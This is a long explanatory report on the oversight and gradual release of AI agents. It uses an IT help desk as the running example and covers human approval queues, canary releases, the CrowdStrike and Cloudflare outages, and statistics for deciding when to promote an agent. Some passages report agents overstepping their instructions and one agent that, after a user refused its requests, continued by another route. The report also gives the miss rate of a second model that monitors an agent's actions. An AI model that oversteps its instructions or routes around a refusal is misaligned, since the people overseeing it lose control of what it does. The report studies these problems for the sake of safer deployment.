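**Rotating reviewers.** The evidence for shorter shifts and rotation is mostly indirect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test also suggests that people should stop before their fiftieth prompt. But neither study tested rotation, and a technician who has just taken over may not know that the same employee asked for a suspicious reset an hour ago. Rotation is easy enough to try, and planted errors can show whether it helps.

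An organization can also require approval only for important actions. The World Economic Forum wants checkpoints at "consequential events", such as actions with significant legal, financial or security effects. If ten of 1,000 actions are harmful and the software can safely let 800 harmless ones through, the reviewer sees ten harmful actions in 200 instead of in 1,000. According to the research on rare targets, this should make the harmful actions easier to catch.

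A direct test of a similar idea had a different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule always allowed the action, never allowed it or required the agent to ask.

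The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who set them let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why the group with rules did worse. It does at least give organizations that cut the number of prompts a reason to measure what share of excessive actions people still catch, rather than assume that people will use the saved time to read more carefully.

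Software can do some of the filtering. In Claude Code's automatic mode, reading files and editing them within a project need no review, and a second model checks riskier actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, this model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. If an IT desk sent technicians only the actions a model had flagged, their queue would be more interesting, but they would never see the errors the model missed. The blind review should therefore include unflagged actions too.

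### The agent and the reviewer as a pair

Suppose the team does all this well and estimates an error rate of 3.3% and a catch rate of 60%. During the pilot, about 13 errors per 1,000 actions reached employees' accounts. If the company then drops the approval step, about 33 will reach them, even though the agent hasn't changed. The pilot's safety record reflects the work of both the agent and the technicians, so it makes the agent look safer than it would be without them.

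Technicians also help in ways that don't show up as corrections. They may clarify a vague ticket before the agent reads it, or take over awkward tickets. As in silent running, nobody learns what the agent would have done after making a mistake, because a technician has already fixed it. The team can recover part of this information by saving the agent's first proposal for every ticket before anyone touches it, including the tickets that technicians took over.

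Refusing a request can also change what the agent does. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then continued by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If a technician rejects one action and approves a slightly different version a minute later, a log of completed tickets shows a success. The team should count the first attempt as an error and check whether the second one got around the objection.

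If technicians catch only 10% of the agent's mistakes, the other 90% are already reaching live accounts, and the pilot is close to an unsupervised trial. The organization can then learn almost nothing about the agent from its approval rate, but it could learn a lot from complaints and account audits from the same weeks, if someone collects them.

When reviewers catch most of an agent's errors, the company needs some evidence from work done without prior approval. It could let the agent complete a small share of password resets by itself, after the usual identity check, and have a technician examine every one within the hour. The company would then see how the agent performs without help and what happens when nobody stops a mistake first. The technician may still miss some errors, so planted cases remain useful.

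## Gradual release in software engineering

Letting an agent complete a small share of resets alone, while the rest still go through a technician, resembles a canary release, in which software engineers give a new version of a program a small share of live traffic and compare it with the old version before widening its use. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried because dangerous gases affected the birds first. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running large services, explains that some faults get through testing and that releasing a new version everywhere at once spreads those faults everywhere.

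### Flags, rings and waiting periods

A feature flag is a switch in a program that turns a function on or off for chosen users. The program checks the switch while it runs, so engineers can install new code everywhere but leave it inactive, turn it on for 20 people, and turn it off again without reinstalling anything. The IT desk could put its agent's reset tool behind a separate flag for each department.

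Rings are groups of users that receive a release one after another. At Microsoft, Ring 0 is the team that develops the service, and each later ring covers a larger share of it. *Deployment strategies*, a Microsoft training text, gives a typical order: the company's own staff, early adopters, a broad group, then everyone. The release advances only if measurements from the current ring meet set criteria. People in an early ring can know that they are testing the release and whom to tell about problems. But developers and early adopters aren't typical users, so a fault that affects only people with old laptops may not appear until the last ring.

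Engineers wait between rings because some faults take time to show. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* calls this wait "bake time". For its online services, Microsoft counts it in periods of heavy use, such as workdays. A release that goes out on Friday evening can look healthy all weekend because few people are using it.

Many companies also automate the rollback. When a measurement crosses a limit, software sends users back to the old version without waiting for a person to decide. This works only if the old version is still running or ready to start.

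### One canary comparison in numbers

Suppose an online shop receives 100,000 requests an hour and normally fails to answer 0.5% of them. Its engineers test a new version with Kayenta, a canary analysis tool that Google and Netflix developed for the release system Spinnaker. The weights below are also invented, but the time settings and pass marks come from Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*.

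1. **Traffic.** The new version, the canary, receives 5% of requests. A fresh copy of the old version, the baseline, receives another 5%. Each handles 5,000 requests an hour, and the existing servers handle the rest.
2. **Metrics.** The software records failed requests, response time and server load once a minute. This gives 60 data points an hour for each metric, above the recommended minimum of 50.
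3. **Duration.** The canary lasts three hours, divided into three runs of one hour.
4. **Score.** After each run, a statistical test checks whether the canary differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain. Passing on failed requests earns 50 points, on response time 30 and on server load 20.
5. **Stopping rule.** A score below 75 ends the canary at once, and its traffic returns to the old version. The final run must score at least 95 for the release to continue.

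A version that fails on errors scores at most 50 and stops after the first hour. One that only overloads the servers scores 80, so it can finish the three hours but can't pass. Engineers can also mark a metric as critical, so that failing it reduces the whole score to zero. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips also describe sending marginal scores to a person for a decision.

The baseline is a fresh copy because a server that has just started behaves differently from one that has run for weeks. It also has to run at the same time as the canary. Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, since time is one of the largest sources of change. After a Monday release, for example, engineers might be comparing a workday with a weekend.

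A canary release limits the damage a faulty version can do by sending it only a small share of traffic. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests an hour and the new version fails 20% of those it handles. A canary with 5% of the traffic would cause 1,000 failures in the first hour, whereas a full release would cause 20,000. Google uses the same proportions, in which the canary's failures amount to 1% of all requests. That increase is easy to miss in the overall error rate, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version.

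The small share also limits what the engineers can detect. Suppose the new version fails 0.6% of requests instead of 0.5%. After three hours, they would expect 90 failures from the canary and 75 from the baseline, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would probably release the version, which would then cause 100 extra failures every hour. If each version had received half the traffic, they would expect 900 and 750 failures, a difference that chance would rarely produce, but half the customers would have used the worse version. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* therefore treats the canary as a check for acute problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves smaller differences to later, larger stages.

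Engineers often want to check a release's results repeatedly so they can stop a bad release early, but an ordinary statistical test is only valid for one check. If the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time with one check, ten evenly spaced checks raise that to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a method used at Netflix that controls the false-alarm rate however often engineers check. The method detected slower video starts after 65 seconds in one canary and a drop in successful starts after 11 seconds in another. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

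That speed depends on Netflix's heavy traffic. Lindon and colleagues note that the test takes longer when data arrives slowly, for instance from a rarely used device. An internal IT desk has the same problem. A canary that receives 5% of the desk's 2,000 weekly tickets would need almost a year to reach the 5,000 cases that the shop's canary handles in an hour.

Canary releases don't catch every problem, even in ordinary software. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud, which promotes the tools Waze uses.

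### Updates that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the software in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these protections didn't cover the frequent updates that specify which attack techniques the software looks for, because CrowdStrike classed these updates as configuration data, not code. On July 19, 2024, one such update crashed Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. By July 29, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

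CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the updates, which could refer to 21 inputs, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the July updates required a specific value for it, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing input.

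CrowdStrike had released the update partly because four earlier updates of the same kind had worked. Those updates did not use the 21st input, so they could not have revealed the fault. An agent's good record has the same weakness. A thousand correct resets of personal accounts are weak evidence that the agent will correctly handle its first request to reset an account that a whole team shares.

A small canary release would probably have caught this fault quickly, because crashes are easy to detect. CrowdStrike now releases these updates to successive rings, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also added tests for every input and a check that stops the program from reading a missing input.

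Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two similar outages in late 2025. In the first, on November 18, its engineers were gradually changing access permissions in a database. Queries to the updated part of the database returned duplicate entries, which made a file for identifying bots too large for the software that reads it. A query regenerated this file every five minutes and the company sent it to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025), so the gradual database change affected every server almost at once.

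The partial change also made the problem harder to diagnose. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

On December 5, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Its engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, causing an outage that lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so turning it off probably seemed safer than the change they were releasing in stages.

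Cloudflare had begun fixing its system for instant changes after the November outage but hadn't finished. Its engineers had followed the standard procedure for an emergency killswitch, which had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. An organization that relies on being able to stop an agent should therefore test the stop mechanism, including while the agent is halfway through a task.

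Cloudflare completed that work in spring 2026. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback, through a new system called Snapstone. If a program can't read a new configuration file, it keeps using the last good one. Some updates go to non-paying customers first. In April 2026, more than 200 employees practiced using emergency access to the company's own tools, because an outage can cut engineers off from the systems they need to fix it.

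A canary doesn't have to take long, which matters to security companies because attackers can exploit any delay. Amados (2026), in *The Data Canary*, describes an incident at Netflix in which a corrupted data feed interrupted playback. Netflix's code canaries missed the problem because no code had changed. The company then built a canary for its catalog data that finishes within ten minutes. When engineers deliberately corrupted the data for about 0.2% of global traffic, the canary detected the problem in 2.5 to 4 minutes.

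An agent's instructions, reference documents and access settings are like these data files, so a company that uses gradual release only for new software versions would miss changes to them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing every prompt change on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At the IT desk, a test at that rate would cover only 40 to 80 tickets in two workdays, so it would need to run longer.

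### Agents released by canary

Some companies already release agents this way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes sending 1–5% of traffic to each new version of a support agent while the team watches error rates, customer satisfaction and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person. The team also runs all its tests before switching to a new underlying model. With 100 million users, even 1% of traffic can provide useful evidence quickly.

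*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a slower sequence for a conversational assistant. The new system first processed replayed requests while the old one served users. It then received a small amount of live traffic, with an immediate fallback, and expanded by region and language. The team kept the old system available throughout the migration. They also logged the assistant's components separately so that engineers could roll back a single faulty component and keep the rest.

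These cases support using the same basic method for agents, which is to limit how many people a new version can affect, run the old version alongside it, and prepare a rollback before starting. Running both versions at once may be even more useful for agents, because their work changes from week to week. If a new laptop model causes a wave of unusual tickets, both versions receive some of them. However, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that researchers developed canary methods for software and have done little formal work on applying them to models whose incoming data is changing.

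### Where agents differ from software

An automatic canary that checks only error codes and response times could promote an agent that resets the wrong employee's account every day. A web server that fails to answer a request usually returns an error code that software can count, but the reset tool reports success even when the agent has chosen the wrong account.

Netflix had a milder version of this problem, since bad catalog data doesn't always produce a technical error. Its data canary therefore measures how often customers start playing a video. An IT desk could check whether an employee logs in soon after a reset, or submits another ticket about the same problem within a week. These measures would catch many failed repairs but not resets granted to impostors, so somebody still has to audit a sample of tickets.

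Software can also check for unusual behavior without being told which actions are right. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security methods, suggests rolling back an agent after a data-leak alert or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. If the old version calls the reset tool about once per reset ticket and the new one calls it twice, the team should investigate even if every ticket is marked as resolved.

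Reducing the canary's traffic reduces the number of mistakes, but not how much harm a single irreversible one can do. Google's calculation counts every failed request equally, and Google acknowledges in a footnote that it doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks. An agent that handles only one ticket in 100 could still give an impostor access to the finance director's email.

Rollback is also less complete for an agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that restoring the old configuration doesn't reverse the effects an agent has already had on outside systems. Ordinary software can have this problem too, since traffic returns to the old version immediately but any data the canary wrote remains, as the software-architecture project arc42 explains. The problem is more serious for agents because their whole job is often to change records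 and send messages.

For agents that change systems or send messages, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends controls on each transaction and prepared ways to compensate for mistakes. An IT desk, for example, could log every setting that a new version of its agent changes, along with the previous value, so that a technician can restore it. A sent email can't be undone this way, nor can a file being read by the wrong person, so sending emails and sharing files need a delay or an approval beforehand. An agent that only reads and summarizes documents is much closer to ordinary software, and splitting its traffic between the old and new versions may be enough.

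A three-hour canary works for the shop because a failed request is visible within seconds, but harm from an agent may not appear for weeks. If an agent gives an employee access to too many folders, nobody may notice until an audit or until someone misuses the access. Suppose this takes four weeks. If the new version handled 100 tickets a week throughout, technicians must recheck 400 tickets. If the company moved all 2,000 weekly tickets to it after one week without visible problems, they must recheck 6,100.

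The waiting period should therefore depend on how long the relevant harm takes to appear. Google gives similar advice for slow work such as video encoding, where the canary must last at least as long as one complete job. Alternatively, the organization can find the harm sooner, for example by having someone inspect every permission change on the day the agent makes it.

### A canary for the IT-support agent

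Suppose version 14 of the agent is in production and the team has rewritten its instructions to create version 15. The team could adapt the shop's canary as follows.

| Setting | Online shop | IT-support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the new version | 5%, or 5,000 requests an hour | 5%, or 100 tickets a week |
| Comparison group | 5,000 requests an hour on the old version | 100 random tickets a week on version 14 |
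| Main measures | Failed requests, response time, server load | Wrong actions found by audit, repeat tickets, cases passed to a technician |
| Duration | Three hours | Four weeks |
| Reason to stop at once | A critical metric fails | One reset without an identity check, or one change to the wrong account |
| Rollback | Requests return to the old version | New tickets return to version 14, and technicians take over open ones and reverse any wrong changes |

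The team should assign employees, not individual tickets, to a version. Otherwise, version 15 might fail to fix an employee's laptop, and the frustrated employee's second ticket might go to version 14, making version 14 look worse. Google warns that a canary's response can affect a later request to the control in the same way. Netflix keeps each user in one group for the whole comparison.

Technicians should audit all 200 tickets each week without knowing which version handled them, which takes ten hours at three minutes per ticket. The team should wait until the end of the fourth week to compare error rates, because repeated checks could produce a false alarm. A serious failure should still end the trial immediately, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends giving someone explicit authority to end it. The paper also treats any version that changes during the canary as a new candidate,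 so the team should prevent version 15 from updating its own memory or instructions until the trial is over.

If version 14 has a 1% error rate, the team should expect about four errors in its 400 tickets. If version 15's rate is 5%, it would make about 20 errors, a clear difference. If its rate is only 2%, it would make about eight, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In that case, giving each version 20% of the tickets would raise the expected errors to 16 for version 14 and 32 for version 15. This would be stronger evidence, but it would require 40 hours of auditing a week and expose employees to four times as many of version 15's mistakes.

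The team can limit what the new version may do as well as how many tickets it gets. Version 15 could look up ticket statuses for everyone from the first day, but reset passwords for only 5% of employees and need a technician's approval for every installation. This gives the team plenty of evidence about the harmless work while limiting the riskier work.

The same design can test whether to remove an approval step. Both groups would use the same version of the agent, but technicians would approve resets beforehand in one group and check them afterwards in the other. At the pilot's estimated error and catch rates, the team could expect about five errors to reach accounts in 400 resets with approval, and about 13 in 400 without it. A difference of that size could be due to chance, so four weeks may not be enough to measure how much protection the technicians provide.

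## How many clean runs justify a promotion

Suppose version 15 of the IT-support agent handles all 400 tickets in its canary trial without an error. An agent that fails on average once in 200 tickets would still have about a 13% chance of the same result, so the team can't conclude that version 15 never fails. To decide whether to promote it, the team needs to know how high its failure rate could plausibly be after 400 clean tickets.

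### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a share p of tickets, and the result of one ticket has no bearing on the next, its chance of completing n tickets without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. An agent with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of n clean runs in a row. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no complications with new endoscopic techniques. The formula works well for samples of more than 30.

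After 500 clean tickets, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. At 2,000 tickets a week, the agent could still fail about 12 times a week, though the true number may be much lower. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes much longer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tickets needed | Pilot, 100 a week | Limited deployment, 500 a week | Production, 2,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
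| 1% | 300 | 3 weeks | 3 workdays | Less than a day |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 workdays |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | Almost 6 years | 60 weeks | 15 weeks |

The company would have to put the agent into production to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 within a few months. Before production, it can reasonably require evidence of a rate below 1%, and perhaps below 0.1%, but it has to deal with rarer failures in some other way.

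Requiring zero failures also holds back many good agents. An agent that fails on 0.5% of tickets is well within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tickets without a failure. The team can instead plan a longer trial that allows a few failures.

| Failures allowed | 95% upper bound after n tickets | Tickets needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 |
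| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775 |

With 775 tickets and up to three failures, the same agent's chance of passing rises to 46%, while an agent that fails on 1% of tickets still has about a 5% chance. The team has to choose the row before the trial starts. If it starts with the first row and moves down after each failure, an unacceptable agent gets several chances to pass.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because it becomes more pessimistic when people combine several risks. Suppose the team tests three parts of the agent's work separately, 300 times each, without a failure. The rule gives each part's failure rate an upper bound of 1%, and adding these bounds gives 3%. But if the three failure rates added up to 3%, the chance of 900 clean tests would be about 1 in 8,000. Taken together, the tests support an upper bound of about 1% on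 the sum of the failure rates. A team should therefore calculate one bound for the whole job instead of adding up the bounds for its parts.

### What small windows miss

The Digital Apprentice's promotion rule caps the correction rate in each window of work. If the cap is 2% and the window is 50 outputs, an agent passes with at most one correction. An agent with a true correction rate of 4%, twice the cap, has a 13% chance of no corrections and a 27% chance of exactly one, so it passes 40% of the time.

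| True correction rate | Chance of passing, window of 50 | Window of 200 | Window of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2% | 74% | 63% | 58% |
| 4% | 40% | 10% | 1% |

Larger windows separate the 1% agent from the 4% agent much better, but an agent whose true rate is exactly at the ceiling will still pass or fail largely by chance. A team that wants to be fairly sure the true rate is below 2% should set the ceiling lower than 2%.

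Requiring several passing windows in a row also makes the test stricter. The 4% agent has only a 6% chance of passing three windows of 50, but the 1% agent's chance falls to about 75%. One in four good agents would have to wait, which may be acceptable for password resets but is probably excessive for adding labels to tickets.

### Clean tickets that count for less

These calculations treat every ticket as a separate chance to fail, but tickets often arrive in groups with the same cause. If a faulty update breaks the same program on 50 laptops, the agent will probably get all 50 tickets right or all 50 wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 500 clean tickets came in groups of ten with an r of 0.5, they would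 count as about 91 independent tickets, and the bound would rise from 0.6% to 3.3%.

A ticket also counts as clean if the agent failed and nobody noticed. If the team catches 60% of failures, it has to divide the bound by 0.6, so 500 apparently clean tickets rule out only failure rates above 1%.

The mix of tickets can change after a promotion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use test results from one setting to predict reliability in a different one. Suppose only ten of the IT desk's 500 clean tickets involved shared team accounts. For those tickets alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. If the agent then moves to a department where a fifth of the tickets involve shared accounts,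 the 0.6% figure is of little use.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. When they fail, one puts files in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes shared documents. To calculate a safety score, they multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtract the result from 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

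The most harmful cases may also be missing from the sample. If one ticket in 1,000 is a reset request from an impostor, there is a 61% chance that a run of 500 tickets includes none. In that case, a clean run would provide no evidence about the failure the IT desk fears most, so the team should count how many tickets could have led to each serious failure.

### Checking until the results look good

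Suppose the team plans to judge an agent after 200 tickets and promote it if its correction rate is 2% or less. As the table of windows shows, an agent with a true correction rate of 4% has a 10% chance of passing. If the team instead checks the overall rate after every 50 tickets and promotes the agent the first time the rate is 2% or less, the chance rises to 45%, because the agent needs to pass only one of four checks. If each check counts only the latest 50 tickets, the chance rises to 87%.

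Clean streaks cause the same problem. An agent that fails on 1% of tickets has only a 5% chance of completing a given set of 300 without a failure. But if the team restarts the count after every failure and waits for 300 clean tickets in a row, the agent will reach that streak after about 1,940 tickets on average, which is less than a week of full volume. The rule of three applies to a run whose length the team fixed in advance, not to the best streak in a long record.

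The simplest solution is to choose one date or ticket count and decide then. This can waste time if the agent is obviously good or bad. A sequential test allows a decision after any ticket but requires stronger evidence for an early one. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War. It compares how likely the results so far would be under two failure rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and stops when the evidence strongly favors one of them.

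For the IT desk, the acceptable correction rate might be 1% and the unacceptable one 4%, with about a 5% chance of a wrong decision in each case. The test then reduces to a points system:

1. The agent starts with 0 points.
2. Each ticket without a correction adds 1 point.
3. Each correction subtracts 45 points.
4. At 96 points, the agent passes.
5. At −96 points, it fails.

The points for each result come from the ratio of its probabilities at the two correction rates. A correction is four times as likely at a rate of 4% as at 1%, while a clean ticket is only slightly more likely at 1% (0.99 against 0.96). On a logarithmic scale, one correction therefore cancels out 45 clean tickets. The limits at 96 correspond to evidence of 19 to 1 in either direction.

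An agent with no corrections passes after 96 tickets, and one with three corrections in its first 42 tickets fails immediately. An agent with a true correction rate of 1% needs about 160 tickets on average. An agent with a true rate of 4% has about a 5% chance of promotion, even if the team checks the score after every ticket.

An agent with a true rate of 2% or 3%, between the test's two rates, could get either result. Tickets that arrive in related groups make the result look more certain than it is, as they do with the rule of three. The team also has to set the rates and limits beforehand, because changing them after seeing the score would bring back the original problem.

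### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants encountered the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. Two papers from 1993 explain these limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of this system would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

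Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. In their model, if an observer knows only that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 500 clean tickets, the IT desk's agent therefore has a 50% chance of completing the next 500 without a failure, and only a 20% chance of completing the first 2,000 in production without one. The team should expect at least one failure in the first full week and have someone ready to handle it.

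Finding and fixing faults during the trial helps less as the trial goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The engineers found the common faults first, and each later repair removed a rarer one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before the repair don't fully count as evidence that the repaired system is reliable.

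In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

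Most office agents don't need aircraft-level reliability. But to show that its agent gives an outsider administrator access less than once in a million tickets, the IT desk would need three million clean tickets, or about 29 years at full volume.

### Evidence that testing can't supply

The requirement can be lower. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If the IT desk's technicians get 6% of tickets wrong, 50 clean tickets are enough to suggest that the agent is no worse overall. This comparison is fair only if the agent's mistakes are no more harmful than the technicians'.

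Simulation can also speed up testing. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that receive work slowly but can process test cases quickly. An IT agent may be one, since it could work through 30,000 simulated tickets in far less than 15 weeks. But somebody has to judge the results. Littlewood and Strigini note in a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing makes the reliability of the test itself the main source of doubt. A checking program that overlooks one type of failure will miss it in every simulated ticket.

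The company may have other reasons to trust an agent, such as the vendor's results at similar companies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that such prior information is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen a failure, and that analysts should be candid about what they know rather than deliberately pessimistic. Suppose the IT desk decides that the vendor's record should count as 1,000 clean tickets of its own. Adding these to its 500 lowers the bound from 0.6% to 0.2%.

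Choosing a threshold, such as 1,000 clean runs, is the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two software products are, so nobody could say how far one product's record should count for another. They also calculated that a team trying to show a typical time to failure of a million hours from only 1,000 hours of testing would essentially have to believe that figure before testing began. Even a good history of promotions is limited evidence. If a company knows only that its first four agents turned out well, their formula gives the fifth a 5/6 chance of doing the same.

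A more practical approach is to limit the damage each failure can do. Suppose the agent has completed 500 resets without approval and without a failure. At 1,000 resets a week, the bound allows up to six wrong ones. If each costs $50 to fix, they cost at most about $300 a week, while dropping the approvals saves $2,000 of technicians' time. The promotion makes financial sense even on this pessimistic assumption. But if one wrong reset could expose the whole payroll, six a week would be far too many. The company could then exclude payroll staff from automatic resets instead of trying to prove that the agent never makes that mistake.

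That exclusion depends on an argument about how the system is designed. A program that rejects resets for listed accounts may have only a few lines of code, and the team can test it against every account on the list, whereas nobody can test an agent against every possible ticket. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system fails rarely from evidence that it has no faults at all. Evidence of no faults is realistic for a short, simple program but not for a language model. The list could still be incomplete, and even a mathematical proof applies only to a formal description of the system, which may omit something about the real one.

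Adding a second agent to check the first strengthens the case for promotion less than it seems to. If each fails on 1% of tickets and their failures are unrelated, both fail on 1 ticket in 10,000. But some tickets are harder than others. Suppose each agent fails on a random 10% of the hardest tenth of tickets and never on the rest. Each still fails on 1% overall, but both fail on 1 ticket in 1,000, ten times as often. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens even when separate teams build the two systems, because both systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Two agents that run on the same model probably have more in common than two separately built systems do.

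Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) add that more evidence can rarely remove all doubt about a claimed failure rate. A promotion record should therefore include the claim and the confidence in it, such as "below 0.6%, with 95% confidence, for resets of personal accounts". The numerical limit of testing depends on the system and on how much evidence the organization can collect. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea, which other writers have attributed to them, that one limit applies to every system.

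### Consistency over repeated runs

Two agents with the same failure rate can fail in different patterns. Suppose both succeed in 80% of runs, but the first always solves the same 80% of tickets and never solves the rest, while the second has an 80% chance on every ticket. Researchers separate these cases with two measures: pass^k, the share of tasks an agent completes in all of k runs, and pass@k, the share it completes at least once. With five runs, the first agent scores 80% on both, while the second scores 33% on pass^5 and almost 100% on pass@5.

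The first agent is much easier to promote. If its failures follow a recognizable pattern, the company can send tickets that fit the pattern to technicians and let the agent handle the rest. Narrowing the range of tickets won't help with the second agent, because it could fail on any of them.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) extends pass^k by rewording the tasks and deliberately causing faults, such as timeouts and incomplete replies from tools. It reports a score for each combination of repeated runs, rewording and faults. The combinations matter because an agent might cope with a vague ticket or a slow tool but not with both at once. Success is judged by the final state of the systems, not by what the agent says in its response.

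The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues uses 12 measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. One measure, outcome consistency, is 1 when every task has the same result on every run. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, an earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. Older published scores are therefore too low and aren't comparable with current ones.

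OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of tasks in simulated airline customer service and scored 0.83 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The earlier GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% and scored 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The test has only 26 tasks, so if one task drops from five successes to four, the average consistency score falls by 0.025. The difference in consistency is therefore too small to mean much, but the gain in accuracy is large. Even an agent that never failed on all 26 tasks could fail on up to 11% of similar ones.

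Consistency was lower on general office-assistant tasks. The 12 highest-ranked agents in Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* scored between 0.52 and 0.72 for outcome consistency. The agent that scored 0.72 completed only 20% of its tasks, so it was consistent mainly because it kept failing. A promotion gate should always pair a consistency score with a minimum success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents tend to choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order. This may not matter when an agent is gathering information, but it does when one step must come before another, such as an identity check before a reset.

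An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if it could recognize its likely failures and pass those tickets to a technician. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. They distinguish calibration (an agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time) from discrimination (an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong). An agent that reports 80% confidence on every ticket and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the tickets it gets wrong.

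Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has improved on the airline tasks and not on the office tasks. For most models, setting aside the lowest-confidence airline tasks raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. The IT desk should therefore test whether its agent's confidence predicts mistakes on its own tickets before using that confidence to choose which resets a technician sees.

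## Clinical trial phases as a model

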